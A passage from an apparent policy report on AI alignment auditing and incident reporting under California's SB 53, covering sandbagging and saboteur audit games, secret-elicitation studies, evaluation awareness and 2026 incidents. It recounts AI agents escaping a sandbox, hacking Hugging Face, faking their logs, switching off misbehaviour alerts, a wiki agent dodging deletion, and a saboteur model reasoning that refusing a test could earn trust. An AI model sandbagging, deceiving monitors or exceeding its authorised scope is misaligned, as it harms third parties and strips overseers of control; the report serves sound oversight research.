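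The agent's report identified only one of the saboteurs. Its transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, including written statements that they intended sabotage, but the agent left this out when it condensed the transcripts into a summary and average scores. Without the human reviewer, Anthropic would have had proof of two saboteurs on file without knowing it, so a notification duty that begins when somebody recognises the evidence wouldn't have applied.

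The test was easy in one important respect because the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide, but it was harder than usual because even the benign versions behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic sells. If the test had used the production version of Sonnet 4.5 for comparison, the agent would have picked out all three saboteurs by itself.

### Models that underperform on tests

Withheld ability has been hard to detect but fairly easy to recover. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged, meaning that they scored below their ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the red team prove that the ability was still there. The other three were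 benign, though two had odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning, that might be mistaken for signs of sandbagging. A blue team of three or four people had to decide which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three benign ones and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

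One of the benign models, Yew, was a small model that the red team had padded to look larger. The blue team put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95% because it expected a larger model to do better, even though its example of a trustworthy model was an unpadded copy of the same model. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the team may have been less than 95% sure.

Reading transcripts failed because Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model. Varying the instructions failed because benign models' scores often rose as much as Cedar's, sometimes in response to irrelevant text such as Bible verses. The best method in this phase was the deception probe, a simple classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty. Probes correctly flagged Cedar across many tests, but they also wrongly flagged other models, and the blue team didn't trust them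 enough to rely on them.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It took one correct worked answer from a test, trained a model on it repeatedly and measured how far the model's score rose. Cedar's scores rose sharply on several tests, and the team changed its verdict on Cedar. The team also cleared one of the benign models. But it ran out of time before trying this on the hacking test, the only one on which Oak was sandbagging, and abandoned its correct suspicion of Oak. In the end, the team judged two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

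After the game, the researchers found that the same training would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13, so the gain from training greatly overstated how much Oak had been holding back. A benign model gained 10 points on a science test from the same kind of training. Training on a different test helped only with Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, and training the models not to refuse requests recovered none of the withheld performance.

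In case 2, the developer could therefore probably prove that its model has the dangerous knowledge, which would be enough to trigger a duty to report recovered abilities. SB 53's deception clause also requires evidence of why the first score was low, which is much harder to get.

The game had only one blue team, and both sandbagging models came from the same base model. The researchers also warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms because of a goal it acquired in training.

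### Secrets and censored facts

A model can also conceal a particular piece of information. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to keep three kinds of secret. Some models gave hints about a word they would never say, others followed a coded instruction without revealing what it was, and the rest gave advice suited to the user's gender while denying that they knew it. A smaller AI model, acting as the auditor, tried to guess each secret.

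The auditor had a success rate above 90% on the coded instruction and the user's gender when the researchers either supplied the opening words of the model's answer or had the model write the user's next message. Neither technique worked well on the secret word unless the researchers combined it with others. Information from the model's internal activity also helped, though less, and adding random noise to that activity helped little.

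The auditor had a large advantage, because the researchers told it what kind of secret to look for. In the gender experiment it had to choose between two answers, so a random guess would have been right half the time. An auditor looking for a hidden objective wouldn't have a list of options to choose from.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) used models that already had secrets instead of planting them. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misrepresent subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The researchers asked two Qwen models 90 questions on 12 such subjects and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts drawn from an uncensored model. The Qwen models often answered falsely, but they were right often enough to show that they had the knowledge.

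Three methods did most to increase truthful answers:

- presenting the question as plain text to continue, without the usual chat formatting;
- showing the model examples of truthful answers to other questions;
- training it further on honest answers about unrelated subjects.

The strongest methods also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none removed every false answer. Asking a censored model whether its own answer was false worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model.

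The researchers deliberately chose questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, which probably made the knowledge easier to bring out. They also knew which facts were missing. The developers wanted the censorship, so it isn't a latent alignment flaw. Still, the study shows that methods designed for planted secrets can work on knowledge that other people have trained a model to suppress.

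### Evaluation awareness and written reasoning

One of the saboteur models in Anthropic's blind test received an unauthorised order to release another AI model. Before refusing, it wrote that its hidden goal was to sabotage the company, and that if the order was a test, refusing might earn it trust for later. Its final answer was the same as a well-behaved model's would have been, so the auditor could tell the difference only from its written reasoning.

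Models on the market also recognise tests. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes how the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Forkast reported that the testing organisation Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at high reasoning effort. The true figure may be higher if Apollo could count only the awareness that Astra put in writing. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaved differently because of it.

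OpenAI's system card for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which a model's written chain of thought contains incriminating information about its misbehaviour. OpenAI had published reassuring results on a related question in March 2026. According to *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026), it tested 13 reasoning models, which mostly failed to follow simple instructions about their chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. Models that fail at this also seem unlikely to be able to keep a plan out of their reasoning.

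OpenAI's Astra model weakens that reassurance. Its system card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, and significantly less than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Sify reported that in some tests Astra deliberately underperformed or carried out sabotage without the monitors noticing. A 2025 paper with several OpenAI co-authors had already called this kind of monitoring "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

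OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* points out that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring. It adds that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions overall, and that OpenAI has seen no sign of reasoning concealed inside ordinary text. These points are a fair defence of Astra's conduct so far, but they are less reassuring about audits, because the tests show that a model with a reason to evade monitoring could sometimes succeed.

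According to Forkast, monitors that see only a model's actions do better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. That should help when a model falsifies a log, as in cases 3 and 4, but it helps much less when a model has a concealed goal it hasn't yet acted on.

### What a clean result proves

OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target, as the company's agents had done in the attack on Hugging Face. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. It said readers should also consider the remaining failures, the evidence of evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

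Part of the uncertainty is statistical. A model that never fails in 100 independent trials could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%. More trials would lower that limit, but they wouldn't help if the model recognised all of them as tests.

The effect of evaluation awareness is easier to see with illustrative numbers. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden objective and that an audit wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. The chance that a model still has a hidden objective after a clean audit is:

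b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

As before, b is the share of flawed models, s the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate.

| Detection rate | Chance of a hidden objective after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3% |
| 40%, because some flawed models recognise the audit | 6.6% |
| 5%, because flawed models look just like sound ones | 10% |

In the last row, the developer learns nothing from the audit, since the chance was already 10% before it began. A clean report looks the same in all three rows, so a developer can estimate the audit's detection rate only by testing it on models with known flaws.

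A clean result may also apply only to the kind of task tested. In an Anthropic study of misalignment linked to reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how training scores a task), further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversational tests. It remained misaligned on longer tasks it carried out as an agent, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. The article's interpretation is that the model behaved when it sensed it was being observed, but the extra training may not have carried over to a different kind of work. Either way, a developer that ran only the conversational tests would have had nothing to report.

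### Planted flaws and real ones

Researchers planted the flaws in most of these experiments, so the success rates may not carry over to flaws that arise in training. Planted flaws are probably easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small and interpretable part of a model, whereas a flaw that emerges over a long training process may be more diffuse. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues had trained some models almost entirely on material related to the secret, which made tools for reading the models' internals look unrealistically effective. They had to add ten times as much unrelated conversation to correct this.

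The auditors in these games also had a reason to keep looking. The *AuditBench* agent was told to identify a planted behaviour, so it never had to consider that there might be none. A developer's own team may stop after a week of clean results, especially if a release date is approaching.

On the other hand, some planted flaws may be harder to find than real ones. The red team in the sandbagging game trained its models to underperform without needing to reason about it first. A model that developed the same strategy on its own might write down its reasons, and a monitor could catch it. The researchers think real cases could be easier or harder to detect, and the results don't show which.

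Audits of production models provide a partial answer. Anthropic built an automated agent for its audit of the Claude 4 models and first tested it on models with planted behaviours, where it found seven out of ten. The agent then found behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including some conversations drifting toward a state the company called "spiritual bliss". In July 2026, Anthropic published four case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI and coached whistleblowers. The falsified labels are fairly similar to the falsified log in case 3.

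So auditors can find flaws that nobody planted. But these behaviours were visible once a test provoked them, which makes them easier to find than a goal that a model conceals. Production audits also can't supply a success rate, because nobody knows how many flaws they missed. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* accepts that evaluations such as Petri are only proxies for real-world misalignment. For concealed goals that arise in training, d is still unknown.

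### Access and outside checks

Whether a developer reports a flaw or says it found none, a regulator may want someone else to check. The methods for checking differ greatly in the access they require.

| Method | Access required | Result in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | Chat or a standard API | Missed the goal in the four-team game; found 35.5% of *AuditBench* behaviours |
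| Supplying the start of an answer, or having the model write the user's messages | An API that accepts unfinished messages | Above 90% on two of three kinds of secret; unreliable for sandbagging |
| Reading the chain of thought | The model's full working text | Exposed a saboteur; less informative for Astra than for earlier models |
| Probes and sparse autoencoders | The model's internal activity, and usually its weights | Useful in places, with false alarms |
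| Searching the training data | The training data | Helped automated auditors win the four-team game |
| Training on a correct answer | Permission to train the model, or its weights | Recovered the ability of both sandbagging models; also raised some benign scores |

Cywiński and colleagues note that before a model's release, outside auditors can generally only send it text and read its replies. They therefore can't use the one method that reliably recovered withheld ability. They are also in roughly the same position as the unsuccessful fourth team, unless the developer lets them control more of the conversation than a customer can.

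In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models, with some external safeguards switched off. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, which covered self-preservation and the ability to undermine safety evaluations, among other things. The exercise shows that even competitors can check each other's models to some extent, though both companies had to consent.

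California's Office of Emergency Services could not repeat any of these tests from the short statement it receives. The EU's Code of Practice gives independent evaluators access to released models, which would let them use the first three methods at best. To check a report of withheld knowledge by further training, they would need the developer to provide more access than that.

Models with openly published weights are the exception, because anyone with suitable hardware can train them or examine their internals. Casademunt and colleagues could therefore study Qwen without asking its developer for access.

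## AI incidents and internal findings of 2026

The auditing experiments show what researchers can find when somebody has planted a flaw. The events of 2026 are a less controlled test, because nobody planted the flaws and the companies had reasons to keep quiet. SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models were in force for most of the year, but in the best-known cases the public learned of the problem from a victim, a journalist or a company's voluntary post. California keeps its incident reports confidential, so the state may know of others.

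### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it did not intend to release. Its staff had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no open route to the internet. The models, running as agents, were told to exploit flaws in software, but some of the tasks were impossible. Agents looked for the answers instead. They reached the internet and inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, according to OpenAI's technical report. About 700 agents took part, Mission Local reported.

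Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, shut it down, and published an account on July 16, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity inside its research systems. The activity had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but while investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. On July 20, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of the same credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI announced the incident the next day. OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection if Hugging Face hadn't already found the breach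 and made it public.

### Warnings from May onwards

The trouble had started two months earlier, on May 8, when an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't reach. It tried to get around the block and failed. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem left a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By May 26, agents had reached the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and going online without permission.

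Two clearer warnings followed. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the hacking test and the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 4 the agents' traffic knocked out the shared service, and the next day responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, closed the routes they knew about and reported the vulnerability to the software's maker. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents were online again.

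OpenAI's report states that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see its significance, and acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. The company also had a better detector than the ones it was using, the automated review system from its commercial products. When it later ran that system on some of the agents' records, it found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

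If the agents' conduct had been reportable under SB 53, the 15-day deadline would have depended on what counts as "discovering" an incident. If OpenAI discovered it when the internal team saw the message board around May 26, the deadline would have fallen around June 10, a month before the attack. If OpenAI discovered it on July 20, the deadline would have been August 4, by which time the public had known for two weeks.

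Outside investigators could not determine what OpenAI knew in May. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent report in late August, but OpenAI had limited their investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. Mission Local reported that the groups also agreed not to examine the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

### Why California required no report

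On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. An office spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That statement gives a reason for having a threshold but doesn't identify which part of the definition the attack failed to meet.

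Arnold and Llerena examined the definition in July and found it uncertain whether the attack met it. The attack had not caused the harm the other categories require, so only the deception clause could apply.

| Part of the deception clause | Reason to think the attack met it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen information | They may just have used every available means, and in July there was no public evidence that they had hidden this |
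| It does so outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour | The test measured hacking on set tasks in a closed environment, and nobody had planned an attack on a real company | The attack still happened during an evaluation |
| Its conduct demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents carried out a complex attack on their own | Most improvements in capability increase such risk, and this attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage |

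Evidence published later weakens the doubt about deception. According to Mission Local's summary of the METR report, which came out about two weeks after Snow testified, the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This resembles the hypothetical falsified log in cases 3 and 4. If OpenAI used those logs to monitor the agents, the conduct looks much more like deception aimed at monitoring than it did in July.

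The increase in catastrophic risk is still the weak point. A developer could argue that the attack fell far short of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Others could reply that hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on a real company, which is fairly good evidence that a worse one is possible. The state's answer is defensible, but other answers are also reasonable.

KQED's simpler explanation was that SB 53 covers only incidents with deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm and expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This omits the law's deception clause and reads the exclusion more broadly than its wording supports. KQED is right that no law required OpenAI to tell the public. California's breach law requires disclosure when a company loses personal data, and it would have applied to Hugging Face if the agents had taken its customers' personal data.

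### Delays in other cases

Other incidents took longer to become public. In *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches dated back to April and that Anthropic disclosed them on July 30. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents probed American government sites in the summer, and OpenAI wrote about this wider activity in September.

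| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | July 20 | Hugging Face on July 16, then OpenAI on July 21 |
| OpenAI agents build a message board and get online | From May | Staff saw part of it around May 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators, by late August |
| OpenAI agents use a German wiki without permission | May and June | By September | Reuters, in September |
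| OpenAI agents misuse government and university sites | At least partly in the summer | By September 25 | OpenAI, with the press naming some agencies |
| Claude models breach three organisations | From April | By July 30 | Anthropic, on July 30 |

The wiki's administrator evidently noticed something and began deleting pages in alphabetical order. One agent created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would survive longer, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. The agents left plenty of traces, but the public did not learn of OpenAI's role for about three months.

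OpenAI explained why it had handled the two cases differently. It treated the Hugging Face attack as a conventional security incident because the attack had compromised both companies' security, and disclosed it the day after making the connection. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI regarded the wiki activity as another example of misalignment, which it had already described in research on its coding agents and in its safety notes for GPT-5.6. OpenAI said this had changed in 2026 because "we've started to see misalignment cause new types of real-world impact".

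This distinction matters for laws modelled on breach notification. A company with a good process for security incidents can leave misconduct by its own models to its researchers, who publish when they have results. The wiki agents may have had much the same flaw as the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI later concluded that the July intrusion came from "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*.

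A developer's silence about containment failures turned out to be weak evidence that it had none. In July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed such failures, KQED warned that Google DeepMind, Meta and others might have had some too. By November, Google and Meta models were also known to have entered other companies' systems during tests, according to AWP's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*.

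### OpenAI's search through its own records

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began reviewing what its models had done online. By September 25 it had notified dozens of organisations. The total later rose to more than 100, and OpenAI said it was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. The review found that models had bypassed access controls, used login details that other people had exposed, and posted information on public sites that somebody then had to clean up.

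Much of this moved from case 4 to case 3, since a record existed but nobody had recognised what it contained. A company can therefore find old misconduct if it keeps its records and has a reason to search them, which in this instance was a public scandal. A developer with clean files and no scandal has much less reason to search 50 petabytes of records.

The review is also the closest thing so far to a systematic collection of misbehaviour by frontier models, but OpenAI decides what counts and generally withholds the names of those affected. It has not published the figures needed to calculate an incident rate, such as the number of comparable tasks completed without incident. The review covers training and evaluations, so it provides little evidence about how models behave when customers use them. In a test that OpenAI built after the attack, the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT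 could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has tried to get a fuller account. He announced a formal investigation in September and then served a subpoena, which the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. By then, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry and attorneys general from 15 states were seeking information from OpenAI.

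On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI. His complaint accuses it of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Bonta's office counts at least 80 incidents and told the L.A. Times that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg" (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

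No court has tested these claims. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singles it out for something every major AI laboratory has encountered. It cited its technical report, the independent report and its notices to affected organisations.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, both of which apply to businesses generally. So the state has relied on subpoenas and general law to learn about the incidents, and it started only after the most serious one was public. An attorney general who hasn't heard of an incident has little reason to send a subpoena. The suit could still force OpenAI to hand over internal test results, some of which might describe flaws that never caused an incident.

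### Flaws with no outside victim

Some of the year's findings involved no outside victim. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

This is fairly close to case 1, in which an audit before release finds an unwanted goal, although a tendency to exceed instructions isn't necessarily a concealed goal. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice required OpenAI to tell the public about the finding, and OpenAI shelved the release, so no transparency report or Model Report was due. At most, the finding might have appeared in a confidential internal-use summary to California.

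The decision also shows that a developer may give up a planned release over test results alone. But it came two months after the Hugging Face attack, while prosecutors and journalists were watching OpenAI closely. This one case doesn't show whether the company would have done the same a year earlier.

In September, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment and published six incidents under it. *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes and broke rules. In one incident, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The company also set up a process for staff to report safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Such a process could have helped in May, when an internal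 team had seen the message board but the leaders responsible for incident response apparently had not heard about it.

OpenAI disclosed a more troubling case on October 20. While working on two internal coding tasks, its agents had weakened and switched off alerts in a system that flags misbehaving models. The company listed no outside party as affected. It said it was assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring and did not "yet have a satisfying explanation" (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

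This may be the nearest real example of what SB 53's deception clause describes. The agents interfered with their developer's monitoring during coding work, apparently not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. However, the incident may not meet two of the clause's requirements. Switching off an alarm is not obviously a "deceptive technique" if the agent does it openly, though it would be if the agent wanted to hide something else. Someone would also have to explain how conduct during two coding tasks demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk. A cautious developer would probably report the incident to the state, but those reports are confidential, so outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI did.

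OpenAI told Forlini that it shares its findings through its safety frameworks and its system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models. SB 53's duty to publish transparency reports gives the cards some legal basis, but the Act does not require developers to measure how easily people can monitor a model's reasoning or how often the model recognises a test. OpenAI apparently chose to measure these things for GPT-6 Astra. Another company could publish a less detailed card without clearly breaking the law.

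Anthropic's July 2026 case studies of sabotage and falsified labels also seem to have been published voluntarily, since no incident had forced the company to release them.

SB 53's supporters hoped it would give policymakers evidence about AI risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the Act, lists getting the government sufficient information on serious incidents among California's remaining tasks. According to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026), OpenAI itself has asked the state to strengthen the law.

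### Do dangerous flaws give early signs?

If serious flaws nearly always cause small, visible trouble first, incident reporting might be enough, because the small incidents would serve as warnings before a large one. The history of the Hugging Face attack partly supports this. Agents spent two months breaking minor rules before they attacked another company. METR had reported months earlier that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. One model that was supposed to update a web app instead submitted a screenshot of a fake version.

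This kind of flaw would also plausibly show early signs, because hard and impossible tasks come up often in training and give a model that will use any means to complete a task many chances to misbehave. The agents also wrote their notes where staff could read them. A goal that matters only in rare circumstances would give a model far fewer chances to misbehave, and a model that understood monitoring would have a reason to wait.

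The trouble with the evidence is that people can list only the flaws they know about, and a flaw that gives signs is much easier to find. This is a selection effect. Suppose a share q of all serious flaws give early signs. Let a be the chance that someone recognises a flaw after it has given signs, and d the chance that testing finds one that has given none. Then:

share of known flaws that gave signs = qa / [qa + (1 − q)d]

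The table uses illustrative numbers, with a set at 90%.

| Share of all flaws that give early signs | Share of known flaws that did, if testing finds 5% of the silent ones | The same, if testing finds 50% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 31% |
| 50% | 95% | 64% |
| 80% | 99% | 88% |

With weak testing, the record looks reassuring even if four-fifths of flaws are silent. If testing found no silent flaws, every known flaw would have given signs, whatever the true share of silent flaws. Better testing makes the record more informative, as the wider gaps between rows in the last column show. The auditing experiments did not establish d for concealed goals that arise in training, so nobody knows which column is closer to reality.

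OpenAI's review of its records is less affected by this problem than a list of scandals, because it looked for incidents that nobody had reported. According to Reuters, the Hugging Face attack remains the most severe incident OpenAI has found, which is modest evidence that the worst conduct tends to get noticed. But OpenAI improved its searches for the types of behaviour seen in that attack, according to its technical report, so the searches probably work best on similar conduct. Because the review searches past actions, it also can't find a concealed goal that a model hasn't yet acted on, like the one in case 5.

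The early signs in 2026 did not lead to early reports either. Staff at OpenAI saw the message board in May and again in June, and the attack went ahead in July. Even if most flaws give warning, someone has to recognise the warning and pass it on.

Because agents switched off alerts, past experience is a less reliable guide to future flaws. Developers use monitoring to collect early signs, so a model that weakens it leaves fewer signs to find. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta's complaint cites that case together with later OpenAI research, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If that trend continues, a smaller share of future flaws will produce visible signs.

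## Industries that must report defects before harm

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May 2026, and no law clearly required the company to tell a regulator. A chemical company with comparable evidence about one of its products would have had 30 days to report it. Since the 1970s, American law has required makers of chemicals, nuclear components and consumer goods to report evidence of serious danger, even if nobody has been hurt. Europe has a similar rule for aviation, and China has one for software.

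| Regime | What a company must report | When it counts as knowing | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chemicals (TSCA section 8(e)) | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment | When an employee who can appreciate the information obtains it | 30 days |
| US nuclear suppliers (10 CFR Part 21) | Information reasonably indicating a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard | When it completes the document that first identifies the problem | 2 days after an executive learns the result of an evaluation, which may take 60 days |
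| US consumer products (section 15(b)) | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a defect could create a substantial hazard, or that a product poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | When a capable employee receives it, or when a careful company would have known | 24 hours, after an investigation that should normally take at most 10 working days |
| US vehicles | A defect related to safety | When it decides, or should have decided, that the defect is related to safety | 5 working days |
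| EU aviation | An event that endangers people or aircraft, or could if nobody corrects it, and may pose a significant risk | When it becomes aware of the event | 72 hours for staff, then 72 hours for the organisation |
| EU software (Cyber Resilience Act) | A vulnerability that an attacker has exploited | When it becomes aware of the exploitation | 24 hours |
| Chinese software (2021 rule) | A vulnerability in the company's own product, exploited or not | When it finds or hears of the vulnerability | 2 days |

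### Chemicals

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) is the clearest example of an evidence trigger. It applies to companies that make, import, process or distribute chemicals. Under 2003 guidance from the EPA, the American environmental regulator, they should not wait for conclusive proof before reporting. The evidence must reliably link an effect to the chemical, but preliminary results from an unfinished animal study can be enough. For the gravest effects, such as cancer and birth defects, companies should report even without evidence that anyone has been exposed, because the EPA presumes exposure if the chemical is on the market. They also can't weigh the chemical's economic benefits against its risk when deciding whether to report.

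A company is considered to have information as soon as any employee who can appreciate its significance has it, so the company can't avoid the duty by keeping bad results from its executives. Those employees must report to the EPA themselves unless the company has a procedure for handling their findings. The procedure must include telling them in writing whether the company reported the findings and, if it didn't, that they have a right to do so. Under a similar rule for AI, OpenAI's time to report would probably have started running in late May, when staff first saw the agents' message board, unless none of them could have understood why it mattered.

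Section 8(e) does not require companies to look for risks. But according to the EPA's question-and-answer page *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, a company is also responsible for information that a prudent company in its position would have, and "negligence or intentional avoidance of information" is no excuse. A chemical maker that never tests may have nothing to report, but one that receives a laboratory's report and doesn't read it risks violating the rule.

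The EPA received 25,222 initial notices between January 1977 and mid-December 2025, according to its *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, a document supporting the programme's renewal. From 2022 to 2024 it received an average of 552 a year from about 35 companies. EPA staff screen every notice to decide which chemicals need a closer look, and the agency publishes whatever the company can't claim as confidential. Many companies have told the EPA that they responded to their findings by warning workers, changing labels, running further studies or halting production. The EPA doesn't say how often each happened, and the companies might have taken some of these steps without the law.

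Compliance was poor enough in the early years that the EPA invited companies in 1991 to audit their own files. By 1996 it had reached settlements with 123 of them. The duty to report evidence had been in force for almost two decades by then, and many companies still had studies on file that they should have sent.

### DuPont's PFOA findings

DuPont used PFOA, a long-lasting industrial chemical, to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, told the company that PFOA appeared to have damaged the eyes of unborn rats. DuPont moved women away from work with the chemical and tested the blood of employees who were pregnant or had recently given birth. It found that PFOA had passed from at least one mother to her unborn child. Of seven babies in the company's records, two had eye or facial defects.

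Seven births are far too few to establish a cause, and 3M later concluded that the damage in the rats came from the way its researchers had cut the tissue. DuPont argued that a chemical crossing the placenta did not itself show harm. But section 8(e) doesn't require proof. DuPont had thought the rat study serious enough to reassign its staff, and it now knew the chemical could reach a human fetus.

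Starting in 1984, the company also tested local tap water and found PFOA in it. By 1991 it had measured concentrations above the limit its own scientists had set for the public. It didn't tell the EPA about the blood result or those water results at the time.

The EPA got the evidence in 2001 from Robert Bilott, who had obtained DuPont's files through a lawsuit on behalf of a farmer whose cattle were dying near a company landfill. The EPA filed a complaint in 2004, and in December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability. The EPA called the penalty the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained, but the whole settlement was less than 1% of DuPont's profit that year. Scientists appointed under the settlement of a residents' lawsuit later found probable links between PFOA and six conditions,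 including kidney and testicular cancer.

The reporting trigger covered the blood result, and DuPont had the result within months of looking for it. The failure was in compliance, the c in the formula for the chance that a flaw gets reported. No outsider could see the file, so DuPont had little reason to expect to be caught, and for 20 years it wasn't. An AI developer with an unfavourable alignment audit would be in much the same position.

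### Nuclear parts and consumer goods

Companies need time to work out whether an odd result is serious, but under SB 53 that analysis might postpone a report indefinitely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits such delays for companies that supply reactors and their safety-related parts.

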